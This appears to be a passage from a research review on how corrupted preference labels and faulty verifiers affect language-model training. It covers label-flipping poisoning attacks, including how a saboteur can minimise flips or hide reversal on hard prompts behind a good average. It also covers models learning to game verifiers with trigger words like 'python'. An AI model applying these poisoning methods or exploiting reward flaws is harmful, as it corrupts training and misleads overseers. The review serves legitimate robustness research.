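A saboteur can also exploit the overlap between comparisons. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) studies an annotator who can change labels but not the outputs, and a reward model that computes a weighted sum of fixed features. The labels affect the trained weights only through one total per feature, which is the preferred output's value minus the rejected output's, summed over all comparisons. When a dataset has far more comparisons than the reward model has features, many different sets of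 labels produce exactly the same reward model, so the saboteur can choose the set that requires the fewest changes.

Kusaka and colleagues proved upper and lower bounds on this minimum number of label flips. They also showed how to convert any label-flipping attack into one that has the same effect with no more flips. In their experiments, this reduced the number of flips most when the reward model had few features relative to the number of comparisons. So counting the labels that an untrusted annotator could change may understate the range of reward models they could produce. However, the proofs assume that the saboteur can set the exact proportion of labels on every comparison, which a real saboteur can only approximate when each comparison has one or two labels.

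The minimum number of flips an attacker needs grows in proportion to the dataset. The honest labels' total force is a sum over all comparisons, so doubling the dataset roughly doubles the force that the flips have to cancel. Yang and colleagues report that Nika and colleagues (2025) proved that the number also grows in proportion to the original dataset when attackers add new comparisons instead of flipping old ones. When few flips are enough, they are a small share of the data, and an attacker can't rely on the same number of flips to work on a larger dataset.

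The most efficient attack flips labels on comparisons whose feature differences point toward the target, whether or not raters found those comparisons hard. None of these results supports choosing which labels to flip mainly by how close the comparison is.

### Guarantees for careless raters

Careless raters don't choose their errors to reach a target. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) derives guarantees for two kinds of careless error. In one, every comparison is equally likely to be flipped. In the other, close comparisons are more likely to be flipped, because the rater follows the Bradley–Terry formula with every gap divided by a constant. Dividing by 2, for example, reduces a gap of 3 to 1.5 and a 95% preference to 82%.

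For uniform flips, they proved that a model's error rate on new comparisons stays close to zero if the two kinds of case are well separated and the noise rate ε is far enough below 50%. The required margin shrinks as the dataset grows. When the separation is poor, the number of comparisons needed grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², as it does for ordinary labels. Almost the same guarantee holds for noise that is heavier on close comparisons, if its rate is suitably matched.

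That equivalence is weaker evidence about borderline cases than it seems, because the proof models the data as two clusters in a high-dimensional space, where nearly every case lies at about the same distance from the boundary. Noise that depends on distance is therefore almost uniform, and a rare group of unusually close comparisons hardly affects the result.

Im and Li also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model, on statements that do or don't express a given trait. They used DPO and two related methods, with noise rates from 0 to 50%. Accuracy followed similar curves under both kinds of noise, and the separation between the classes affected it more. The average positive and negative statements were more than three times as far apart in the model's internal features for "willingness to make acausal trades" as for "desire to remove safety precautions", and accuracy on the first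 trait held up to higher noise rates.

If the errors are independent, their theorem depends only on the average flip rate, even when the rate varies between comparisons. They expect more harm from an adversary who picks the worst arrangement of errors.

### Uniform and close-pair flips at the same rate

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test, comparing both patterns of noise on the same model and data. They trained Qwen-3-1.7B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH dataset of conversations with an assistant. To concentrate flips on close comparisons, they scored each reply with an ordinary reward model and made a flip more likely the closer the two scores were. They scaled the flip probabilities to average 20% or 40%.

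They tested ordinary training and several methods designed for noisy labels. Their own method replaces the usual loss, −log σ(Δ), with

−log[(e^Δ + a)/(e^Δ + 1)],

where Δ is the model's reward gap and a = ε/(1 − ε) for an assumed noise rate ε. With a = 0, this is the usual loss. A larger a weakens the push from comparisons that the model confidently ranks the other way, on the assumption that their labels are probably wrong.

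The table shows how often each trained system's answers beat the starting model's, as judged by GPT-5. For a reward model, this is how often the answer it scores highest out of 20 beats the starting model's default answer.

| Training method | Uniform, 20% | Close pairs, 20% | Uniform, 40% | Close pairs, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 55.5% | 56.8% | 43.9% | 46.0% |
| Reward model, older correction | 62.5% | 58.0% | 52.1% | 48.2% |
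| Reward model, new loss | 61.8% | 59.5% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Ordinary DPO | 68.2% | 68.7% | 58.2% | 56.4% |
| DPO, older correction | 72.9% | 73.3% | 68.1% | 63.7% |
| DPO, new loss | 81.2% | 77.9% | 73.0% | 68.0% |

For ordinary training, the placement of the flips made little difference. The gaps are about two points or less, and chance can produce gaps that large with 1,000 test prompts. The noise-resistant methods still beat ordinary training under both patterns, but most of them did worse when the flips fell on close comparisons. With 40% noise, the new DPO loss did five points worse with flips on close comparisons than with uniform noise.

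The shape of the new loss may explain this. Its gradient is largest for comparisons whose gap is just below zero, between about −0.5 and −0.1 for the values of a that the team tried. Flipping a close comparison puts its gap in this range, while flipping a clear one puts the gap far below zero, where it has little effect on training. DivideMix and the other filters in the photograph experiments also lost some of their advantage when errors fell near the boundary.

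The theory behind the loss also assumes that honest raters always agree with one another, so it treats all disagreement as noise. With a = 0.8, which Wang and colleagues recommend as usually sufficient, the loss converts the close pair's honest 55% into a gap of 2.9 instead of 0.2. This greatly exaggerates the gap between the two jokes, though it is perhaps an improvement for the two proofs. If corruption lowers the 55% to 49.5%, the loss also exaggerates the reversal, from a gap of −0.02 to about −0.2.

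The flips in this experiment reversed the recorded label whether or not it was correct. Im and Li cite an estimate that 25 to 30% of HH's labels are already wrong. Those errors probably cluster on close comparisons, where many flips would have corrected a mistake. At 40% noise, the labels on the closest comparisons may have been flipped more than half the time, which would be enough to reverse some of them. But the experiment did not consistently make the labels on close comparisons wrong, as in the two-pair example.

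### Flips between preferences of similar strength

Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, tested a different kind of label, for which annotators look at two comparisons and decide which shows the stronger preference. The training method uses these judgments to set how large a reward gap to aim for. The team trained Llama-3.2-3B this way on UltraFeedback, a dataset in which language models scored the replies.

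One experiment imitated realistic mistakes by making a comparison more likely to be reversed when the two preferences were similar in strength. It raised the overall noise level in five steps and tested two ways of pairing up the comparisons. From the lowest noise level to the highest, accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3% with the first pairing and from 67.2% to 69.5% with the second. The models' win rate against ordinary DPO stayed at 56% with the first pairing and rose from 56% to 59% with the second. In a separate test with uniform flips at rates of 10%, 30% and 50%, the win rate fell with both pairings.

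The team didn't match the noise rates in the two tests, so this is only weak evidence that uniform noise does more harm. The flipped labels also recorded only how strong a preference was, so none of them favoured a worse reply over a better one. And accuracy was a poor measure of label quality here, because with one of the pairings it rose slightly even when uniform flips at 50% had removed all the information from the labels.

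The results without added noise bear more clearly on borderline cases. One of the two pairings gave every preference equal weight, and the other gave strong preferences more weight. The model trained with equal weights was more accurate (80.0% against 71.1%), mainly because it ranked more of the close comparisons correctly. But its replies beat those of ordinary DPO only 57.8% of the time, against 62.4% for the other model. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that it had learned weak, noisy preferences at the expense of strong ones. If so, errors on close comparisons may lower a model's measured accuracy more than the quality of its writing, at least when the replies really are of similar quality.

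### Predictable flips

Plain DPO did very badly when flips followed a recognisable pattern. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) scored each comparison using the length of the replies, how predictable their text was to a language model, and the gap between their implied rewards. They gave these features random starting weights, adjusted the scoring rule to produce the noise rate they wanted, and flipped every comparison that scored above a threshold.

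They trained Pythia-1B, another small open model, on UltraFeedback and on HH_Golden, a version of the HH data in which the better reply is usually obvious. The table shows how often the trained model ranked the better reply higher in clean test data. FA-DPO is the team's method, which estimates during training how likely each comparison is to have been flipped.

| Data and method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
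|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, DPO | 61.8% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| UltraFeedback, FA-DPO | 67.2% | 69.8% | 70.8% |
| HH_Golden, DPO | 93.5% | 83.5% | 58.6% |
| HH_Golden, FA-DPO | 99.2% | 98.1% | 98.8% |

Larger models showed the same pattern. At 40% noise on UltraFeedback, Llama-3.1-8B reached 65.0% with DPO and 78.9% with FA-DPO, and Mistral-7B reached 62.1% and 78.5%.

These flips weren't concentrated on close comparisons, since the rule could flip clear ones too and the team had removed nearly tied pairs from UltraFeedback before adding the noise. The team also didn't test uniform noise at the same rates, so the results can't show which pattern is worse. They show that systematic errors can almost cancel what DPO learns even when the correct choices are obvious, and that a method that learns the pattern of errors can undo most of the damage. When FA-DPO estimates more than a 50% chance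 that a label was flipped, it trains toward the opposite label.

To do that, the method needs a reliable estimate of which choices are correct. Xu and colleagues proved that the estimated flip pattern converges on the true one if the language model already predicts honest preferences accurately. In practice, they begin with a warm-up phase that fits the flip estimates to what the language model has learned early in training. Accuracy on HH_Golden at 20% noise was 97 to 99% with the warm-up and 77 to 85% without it. If most labels on some kind of comparison are wrong, early training on those labels would teach the wrong preference, and the model would have to learn the correct one from other comparisons.

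### Removing the most influential comparisons

Another defence limits the damage from wrong labels without trying to find them. The force of a flip depends only on β and the feature difference, so a developer can calculate it for every comparison before training. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), Yang, Xu and Lai propose removing the K comparisons where a flip would have the most force, where K is the largest number of flips the developer expects. A milder version keeps these comparisons but gives them less weight.

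The team tested both versions on three preference datasets, Stanford Human Preferences, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, mainly with log-linear models. They report that complete removal helps most when the flips fall on high-impact comparisons. This finding doesn't show whether flips on close comparisons do more harm than uniform noise, because the method ranks comparisons by influence, regardless of how close they are. For example, it would remove a close comparison between an accurate reply and a warm one but keep one between two drafts of the same reply.

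Removing comparisons can also do harm when nobody has tampered with the data, because the discarded comparisons may be the ones that best show how people weigh accuracy against warmth. Yang and colleagues bound the combined error from the lost data and the remaining flips. Their explicit worst-case bound is never lower than the same kind of bound for ordinary DPO, which loses no data. The argument for removing comparisons therefore rests on the experiments and on how likely saboteurs are to target the most influential comparisons.

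## What happens when a model is optimised against a faulty judge?

Preference training usually starts from a fixed set of comparisons, but a language model trained against a verifier keeps writing new answers for the verifier to mark, so it can gain from a predictable marking error thousands of times. Random errors mostly slow this training, while errors the model can learn to trigger can ruin it. Errors concentrated on hard prompts could make the model worse on those prompts while it improves on all the others, though this prediction comes from a formula, not an experiment.

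### Marking answers in groups

The usual method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one prompt, say 16 proofs of the same theorem, and the verifier marks each one 1 or 0. The algorithm subtracts the group's average mark from each answer's mark, then divides by the group's standard deviation to get the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable.

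If four of the 16 proofs pass, each of them has an advantage of 1.73 and each of the other twelve has −0.58. If all 16 get the same mark, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

A verifier's false-positive rate F₊ is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false-negative rate F₋ is the share of right answers that it fails. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, combine the two into a single number:

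J = 1 − F₊ − F₋.

J is the pass rate of right answers minus the pass rate of wrong ones. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, 0 for one that passes answers at random, and negative for one that passes wrong answers more often than right ones. If uniform noise flips a perfect verifier's marks at a rate ε, J is 1 − 2ε, the same factor by which uniform noise weakens ordinary labels.

Suppose that a share p of the model's answers to a prompt are wrong. Right answers get an average mark of 1 − F₋ and wrong answers get F₊, so the average over all answers is (1 − p)(1 − F₋) + pF₊. Subtracting this from each gives

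right answers: Jp, and wrong answers: −J(1 − p).

With a perfect verifier, these would be p and −(1 − p). Random errors therefore multiply the signal by J. Training favours right answers when J is above zero and wrong answers when J is below zero. At zero, it favours neither, and the model drifts.

Dividing by the standard deviation σ of the marks affects the speed of learning but not its direction. Rad and colleagues derive that the share of wrong answers changes at the rate

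dp/dt = −η(J/σ)p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate. If J stays above zero, p eventually falls to zero, however small J is. Errors then determine how long learning takes but not where it ends. If J stays below zero, p rises to one. The formula also shows that a model that never produces a right answer to a prompt can't learn from it, because p is one and nothing changes.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training a small Qwen model to write Python programs, varying the rate of random error in its feedback. Accuracy rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, reports that the type of error also mattered. At J = 0.3, accuracy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% without errors.

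The factor σ may explain the difference. Suppose 80% of answers are wrong. A verifier that passes 10% of wrong answers and fails 60% of right ones has J = 0.3 and J/σ = 0.82. Swapping the two rates leaves J at 0.3, but the marks vary more, so J/σ drops to 0.63. When most answers are wrong, false positives slow learning more than false negatives do.

### Applying J to easy and hard prompts

Training compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a single J for a whole dataset can be misleading. Suppose J is 0.9 on 80% of prompts and −0.1 on the hard remainder. The average is 0.7, which suggests fairly fast learning. But on the hard prompts, wrong answers get higher marks than right ones on average, so training makes the wrong answers more probable. Accurate marks on the easy prompts can't correct this, because answers to different prompts aren't compared. This is an inference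 from the formula that Rad and colleagues didn't test.

J can turn negative at the same point where most labels become wrong. Suppose an honest judge marks a share a of right answers correctly, and the same share of wrong answers. If someone then replaces a share d of the marks with wrong ones, picked without regard to whether they were already wrong, J is 2a(1 − d) − 1. For an honest accuracy of 55%, J reaches zero when d reaches the 9% threshold given earlier.

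The next table applies this to a dataset in which honest marks are 95% accurate on easy prompts and 55% accurate on the fifth of prompts that are hard. Someone then replaces 3.6% of all marks with wrong ones.

| | J, easy prompts | J, hard prompts | Average J |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corruption | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.74 |
| 3.6% spread evenly | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.68 |
| 3.6% all on hard prompts | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.70 |

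The pattern that reverses learning on hard prompts again has the better average.

A judge's leniency does less harm in group comparison than in training a classifier on the same judgments, because subtracting the group average removes any leniency that the judge shows to right and wrong answers alike. The raters in an earlier example, who passed 60% of invalid proofs and 70% of valid ones, would mislead a classifier about the invalid ones. But their J is 0.1, so reinforcement learning would still favour valid proofs, though slowly.

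The immediate loss from a negative J may also be small. If only a fifth of the model's answers to hard prompts were right before training, a complete reversal would lower accuracy by 20 percentage points on those prompts and 4 points overall. The model would also miss the improvement that uncorrupted marks would have brought, although learning at J = 0.1 would have been slow anyway.

The formula's weakest assumption is that each prompt has its own p. But every prompt trains the same network, so a method the model learns on easy prompts may help it on hard ones. Whether the reversal happens depends on how much of that learning carries over.

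### Random errors in practice

Some learning clearly carries over. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Lv and colleagues flipped all the marks on 40% of the questions. On a flipped question J is −1, so the update favours wrong answers. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% when no marks were flipped. It didn't learn when half the questions were flipped, so the improvement at 40% depended on most questions being marked correctly.

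The flipped questions in that experiment were a random sample, so a network had no way to learn one rule for them and another for the rest. Hard prompts may share recognisable features. If they do, a network could learn a wrong rule for them alone, much as it can when wrong labels are concentrated in one cluster of similar images.

Tolerance for random errors also varies between models. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the questions were flipped, although J averaged 0.4 and the formula predicts only slower learning. Real training also has a limited budget and often penalises moving far from the starting model. With such a penalty, training stops where the penalty balances the reward signal, so a smaller J can lower final accuracy as well as slow learning. El Mansouri and colleagues used a fixed budget and this penalty, and found that random flips lowered scores by between 0.2 and 30.7 points,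 depending on the model and settings.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested whether the grouping of flips matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems, with 16 programs per group, and scored each program mainly by the share of unit tests it passed. In some runs they flipped the results of a whole group at once, and in others they flipped programs or individual test results separately. The table shows the best validation score with 10% of results flipped.

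| What was flipped | Best score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.900 |
| Whole groups | 0.891 |
| Individual programs | 0.864 |
| Individual test results | 0.854 |

J is 0.8 in all three noisy conditions, so it can't explain the differences. The conditions with individual flips had only two runs each, but a second model showed the same pattern. When Plesner and colleagues raised the rate of whole-group flips, the average of two late evaluations stayed within one point of the clean score at rates up to 20% and was two points below it at 30%.

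Flipping a whole group reverses every advantage in it. At a flip rate ε, the average advantage is 1 − 2ε times the correct one, and the ranking of answers within the group is either right or exactly backwards. Individual flips can also create false differences between answers. If all 16 programs are right, flipping the whole group leaves the marks equal, so nothing changes. But if one program is wrongly marked as failing, its advantage is −3.9, and the model learns to avoid a correct program. At a 10% rate, individual flips would disturb 81% of such groups. These false differences cancel out on average, but they add a lot of scatter, and they become more common as the model improves and more groups are entirely right.

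The flips were also redrawn each time the model returned to a problem, so a group that pushed the model the wrong way in one round would probably push it the right way in the next. A verifier that systematically misjudged some kind of hard problem would instead make the same mistake every time.

J can fail to predict whether a model improves. Rewards assigned at random, with J = 0, raised the MATH-500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Gupta and Joshi list several competing explanations, including that the Qwen model may have already seen many of the test problems. Qwen's results on that benchmark are therefore poor evidence that training tolerates faulty rewards.

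### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) gave a verifier precisely defined flaws. Their models added and subtracted decimal numbers, so they could always check the true answer. The table shows the share of new problems that two models solved after training.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
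| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Fails a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Fails right answers that use a common formatting symbol | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Systematic false negatives did little lasting harm because the models could avoid them. When the verifier marked every English answer wrong, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. Systematic false positives did much more harm because the models learned to give wrong answers that the verifier accepted.

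The two trigger words had different effects because they appeared in different kinds of answer. A model rewarded for "Certainly" began an otherwise normal solution with the word. Once nearly all its answers passed, the marks no longer distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and its arithmetic stopped improving. A model rewarded for "python" wrote imitation code followed by a made-up output, so training replaced its arithmetic with guessing.

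Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing the trigger would have under a perfect verifier. They trained 51 models, each with a different three-word trigger. Triggers that were common from the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. For example, a model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating its instructions, and only 2% of its answers were right. The trigger "let me verify" also had a negative conditional advantage but was rarer, and rewarding it did no harm because correct answers without the phrase displaced it.

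The reward also had to be reliable. When "python" passed only half the time, the models didn't exploit it, and training was only slightly slower than normal. This is probably because an ordinary attempt is more likely to pass than "python" once more than half of ordinary attempts are right. When "python" passed 80% of the time, the Qwen model at first moved towards collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps.

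Measuring J before training would not have predicted these outcomes. If few early answers contain the trigger, the verifier's false-positive rate is low and J is close to one. As the model learns to use the trigger, the false-positive rate rises toward 100% and J falls toward zero.

The near misses in the table most closely match errors on borderline cases, because the verifier passed only the wrong answers nearest to the right one. Passing near misses did far more harm than passing a random half of wrong answers. But the verifier's error rates differed between the two cases, because the models learned to give approximate answers and nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps. In another test, the verifier passed near misses on only one side of the true value. This halved the range of wrong answers that could pass but led to worse results, probably because the models learned to consistently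 overestimate or underestimate.

Using a perfect verifier on every tenth step was enough to restore most of the learning lost to the "Certainly" and near-miss errors. The team had to use it on every second step to prevent collapse with the "python" error.

Language models used as verifiers can have similar flaws without anyone planting them. Plesner and colleagues replaced their unit tests with a model that predicted whether each test would pass. The trained model's best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. The smaller judge's marks kept rising while the true score fell. The team did only one training run with each judge, and a larger judge may differ in which errors it makes as well as how many.

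### Flawed tests that did little harm

Training doesn't always amplify a recurring false positive. In a preregistered experiment reported in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set had about three tests per task and let some wrong programs through. The replacement had about 105 per task. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each set, for 400 steps per run, and scored it on new tasks with the stricter tests.

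The model trained with the stricter tests did only 0.20 percentage points better, and the upper confidence limit of 0.75 was well below the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance. Two other small models gave similar results. The weak tests had inflated the marks during training by 8.4 points, and nearly half of the wrongly rewarded programs contained real bugs. But their share didn't grow during training, and the untrained model already wrote many of the same wrong programs. The weak tests seem to have rewarded mistakes the model was already making without teaching it to make more of them.

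The formula suggests another reason. A correct program nearly always passes a weak test, so the false-negative rate is close to zero and J is about 1 − F₊. Weak tests can reduce J to zero on a task by passing every program, but they can't make it negative, and so reverse learning, unless they also fail correct programs.

The errors in this experiment were concentrated in particular tasks. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task before training, and the share that passed only the weak tests closely predicted where false positives would later occur, even after accounting for task difficulty. The main model improved less on new tasks with weak tests when it had trained with the weak tests. This didn't clearly replicate in the other two models, so it's uncertain whether an unchanged average hid a loss on those tasks.

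### Do verifiers err more on hard problems?

The concern about hard prompts matters mainly because verifiers' error rates differ between problems. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured this with 15 language models that judged one another's answers without an answer key. They used 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, ranked by how often the 15 models solved them. With GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the verifier, they found that it rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% in the easiest, according to figures given by Gupta and Joshi.

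The verifiers often solved the problem themselves and compared their answer with the one they were checking. On hard problems their own solutions were often wrong, which led them to reject correct answers. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false rejections on hard problems, its own solution was wrong.

Problem difficulty had no consistent effect on how many wrong answers the verifiers caught. The ability of the model that wrote the answers mattered much more. On mathematics, one verifier, Qwen2.5-72B, caught 68% of the wrong answers by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. One problem was to find the chance that two numbers, each drawn from the first six primes, have an even sum. The weaker model's solution contradicted itself and gave 100%, which the verifier rejected. GPT-4o's solution left out the case where both numbers are 2 and gave 25/36 instead of 26/36, but its reasoning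 was otherwise consistent, and the verifier accepted it.

If the same happens as a model improves during training, J will fall. Even if Qwen2.5-72B had passed every correct answer, J would have been at most 0.68 for the weaker model's answers and 0.17 for the stronger model's. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has measured this decline directly during reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of right answers passed and the share of wrong answers caught. J is twice the balanced accuracy minus one. On hard mathematics problems, balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even for the better verifiers, so J was about 0.3. On hard logical reasoning problems, it was below 50%, so J was negative even without any corruption.

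For example, suppose a verifier always answers a three-option question wrongly and passes only answers that match its own. It fails every right answer. If the wrong answers are split evenly between the two wrong options, it passes half of them, so J is −0.5. With more options, fewer wrong answers match the verifier's own, and J is closer to zero. Zhou and colleagues found balanced accuracy below 50% only on the reasoning problems, some of which had just three options.

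Verifiers that reason at length before deciding produced more false positives and more false negatives on hard problems than on easier ones.

An answer key removes most of this dependence on the verifier's own ability, but other errors remain. *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of 226,000 answers rejected by a rule-based checker were right. Many such errors come from unexpected notation or formatting. An answer key also can't detect bad reasoning that happens to reach the right result, which is a false positive if the aim is to train valid reasoning. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), researchers read a model's solutions to 20 problems at each of five difficulty levels. Among solutions with the right final answer, the share with faulty reasoning was under 5% at the easiest level and 30% at the hardest, though the sample was small.

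### The comparison nobody has reported

Gupta and Joshi's survey, which covers work up to September 2026, describes no experiment that compares reward errors concentrated on hard prompts with the same number of errors spread evenly. The evidence that verifiers err more on hard problems comes from judging finished answers. The training experiments placed errors at random, tied them to features of the answer, or used the errors a test suite already had.

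The closest evidence about reversed marks on particular questions comes from Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct entries in an answer key with wrong answers the model had given. On a question with a wrong key, every right answer fails and some wrong ones pass, so J is negative. Yet Gupta and Joshi report that replacing the whole key lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by only 9.8 points compared with training on the correct key. About 16% of the supposedly wrong entries were right, which may have reduced the damage. Still, the result suggests that rewarding wrong answers to particular questions doesn't necessarily make a model give wrong answers to new ones.

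A direct test could start with problems that have known answers and a verifier that is right 95% of the time on easy problems and 55% on hard ones. Researchers would corrupt 3.6% of its marks, either evenly or only on hard problems, and keep each wrong mark the same whenever the model repeated the answer. They would then measure accuracy on new hard problems separately from average accuracy. The formula predicts that accuracy on hard problems will slowly improve if the corruption is even and slowly decline if it is only on hard problems. If accuracy on hard problems rose in both cases, learning from the easy problems would have outweighed the reversed marks.

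## How good is honest judgement on the hardest tasks?

How many corrupted labels it takes to reverse a verdict depends on how often honest judges are right. The examples so far have assumed 55% for hard proofs. Studies of expert work suggest that accuracy ranges from about 95% for competition-style proofs to little better than chance for quick solo judgements of research proposals. When an AI has already given a convincing wrong answer, most honest judges may be wrong even without corrupted labels.

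### Which research proposal is better?

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models can judge AI safety proposals as well as researchers in the field can. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 short proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers per question. Each worked alone at first, then discussed the proposals with a partner and revised their scores.

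The solo scores hardly agreed. When one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference 53% of the time. When the first researcher reported strong confidence, agreement was 59% before the discussion and 68% after. Averaging the partners' solo scores brought no improvement, so the discussions seem to have added information, for example by exposing a misreading.

The final benchmark keeps 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher still had strong confidence after the discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. That researcher's preference is the label. Baig and colleagues checked the labels against scores from researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the labeller. In the 85 pairs without ties, these scores favoured the same proposal as the label 77% of the time.

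The labels therefore record considered opinions rather than how the research turned out. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92. The 77% also depends on which pairs the team kept when it limited how often a proposal could appear. Other choices gave between 70% and 82%.

### From agreement to accuracy

Agreement between judges isn't the same as accuracy. If two judges are each right with probability a and err independently, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the rate of agreement is

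A = a² + (1 − a)², which gives a = ½ + ½√(2A − 1).

The table applies this formula to the *TASTE* data and to the two sets of graded proofs described earlier. The last column shows the share of labels above which a saboteur who flips only correct labels would reverse the majority.

| Judgement | Agreement | Implied accuracy | Flips needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a competition-style proof valid? | 90.4% | 95% | 45% |
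| Which safety proposal is better? (benchmark pairs) | 77% | 87% | 37% |
| Is the logic of a research-level proof faulty? | 66.7% | 79% | 29% |
| Which safety proposal is better? (all solo scores) | 53% | 62% | 12% |

These figures are rough. Judges who share a blind spot agree on wrong answers, which makes the implied accuracy too high. The bottom row is especially uncertain, because 53% agreement is statistically hard to distinguish from 50%, which would imply 50% accuracy and a threshold of zero. For the benchmark pairs, the formula assumes that the labeller and the checkers are equally accurate. If the labels are always right, the checkers' accuracy is 77% and the threshold is 27%.

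Each row also averages over easier and harder cases. *TASTE* allows a partial breakdown by difficulty, because pairs with similar scores tend to be harder to compare. Among the strong-confidence judgements made after discussion, agreement was about 80% for pairs at least two points apart. The published counts imply about 61% for pairs one point apart, which corresponds to an accuracy of 73%. But a wide gap didn't guarantee an easy comparison, since agreement on pairs at least two points apart was between 45% and 56% when researchers had weak or medium confidence after discussion.

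### Ambiguous or hard to judge?

The proofs are hard to judge, but each is either valid or not. The proposals raise some questions that have a right answer and others that may not. Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a language model sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about earlier work. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. These three causes account for about half of the disagreements, and all concern questions with a right answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

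In another 21% of disagreements, the researchers weighed importance, novelty and ease of completion differently. Those cases are closer to ambiguous, because two well-informed people could keep disagreeing. The remaining disagreements came from confusing text, doubts about how well a proposal answered its question, and other causes. By the earlier argument about reversed verdicts, corruption would do much more damage to the half of disagreements that had right answers than to those about priorities.

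The time limits probably lowered accuracy too. Researchers had 90 minutes to score 15 proposals alone and another 60 minutes to discuss them, or ten minutes per proposal. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. The figures therefore describe quick expert review rather than the best that experts can do. A developer collecting thousands of judgements would probably use quick review too.

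Low agreement also makes comparisons between people and AI hard to interpret. In a side test without discussion, researchers preferred proposals from the team's AI system to paraphrased human ones about half the time. They agreed with one another only about half the time, so guessing would have produced the same result.

### AI judges on the same tasks

The best of the 19 models in the original test, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the others matched between 41% and 59%. Only Fable 5 was clearly above chance, though narrowly. On the 63 pairs where most of the expert checkers agreed with the label, it matched 64%, so disagreement among them explains little of its shortfall. Its accuracy rose with longer reasoning, from 48% at low effort to 60% at maximum effort. Fable 5 was the only model that improved with effort both when comparing pairs and when scoring proposals one at a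 time.

Some of the models' errors were systematic. The instructions told judges not to focus on how well a proposal answered its research question, but the models did so anyway when both proposals answered the same question. On those pairs, Fable 5 matched 31% of the labels with the question visible and 47% with it hidden. Hiding the question raised five leading models' average agreement with the labels by 17 percentage points. There were only 18 such pairs, but most of the other models showed the same pattern. If a developer used one of these models as a judge in training, a proposal writer could learn to echo the question instead of improving the research.

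An AI judge's accuracy can also depend heavily on its instructions. *SoundnessBench* (2026) asks models to separate sound research proposals from unsound ones, using labels derived from reviews at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Experts relabelled some of the proposals without relying on those reviews. Against the experts' labels, Llama-3.3-70B recognised every sound proposal but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it recognised 74.4% of the sound proposals and 55.6% of the unsound ones. J, the pass rate of right answers minus that of wrong ones, rose from 0.05 to 0.30. With the first prompt, the judge approved almost everything, and a small amount of corruption could have made J negative.

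### Judges who have already seen an answer

People who check AI outputs usually see the AI's answer before forming their own view. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studies how this affects their judgement, starting with a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues in which people who could talk with a language model answered difficult questions better than people alone or the model alone. This seemed to show that simple conversation helps people oversee a model.

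Recchia and colleagues suggest a less encouraging explanation, which is that many participants answered the questions they knew and copied the model's answer to the rest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, conversations that ended in a right answer had 4.5 human turns on average, compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Accuracy was highest when people asked the model nothing. The turn counts don't prove the explanation, because people may also have talked longer about harder questions. On a second task, which involved stories too long to read in the time available, conversation length made no significant difference.

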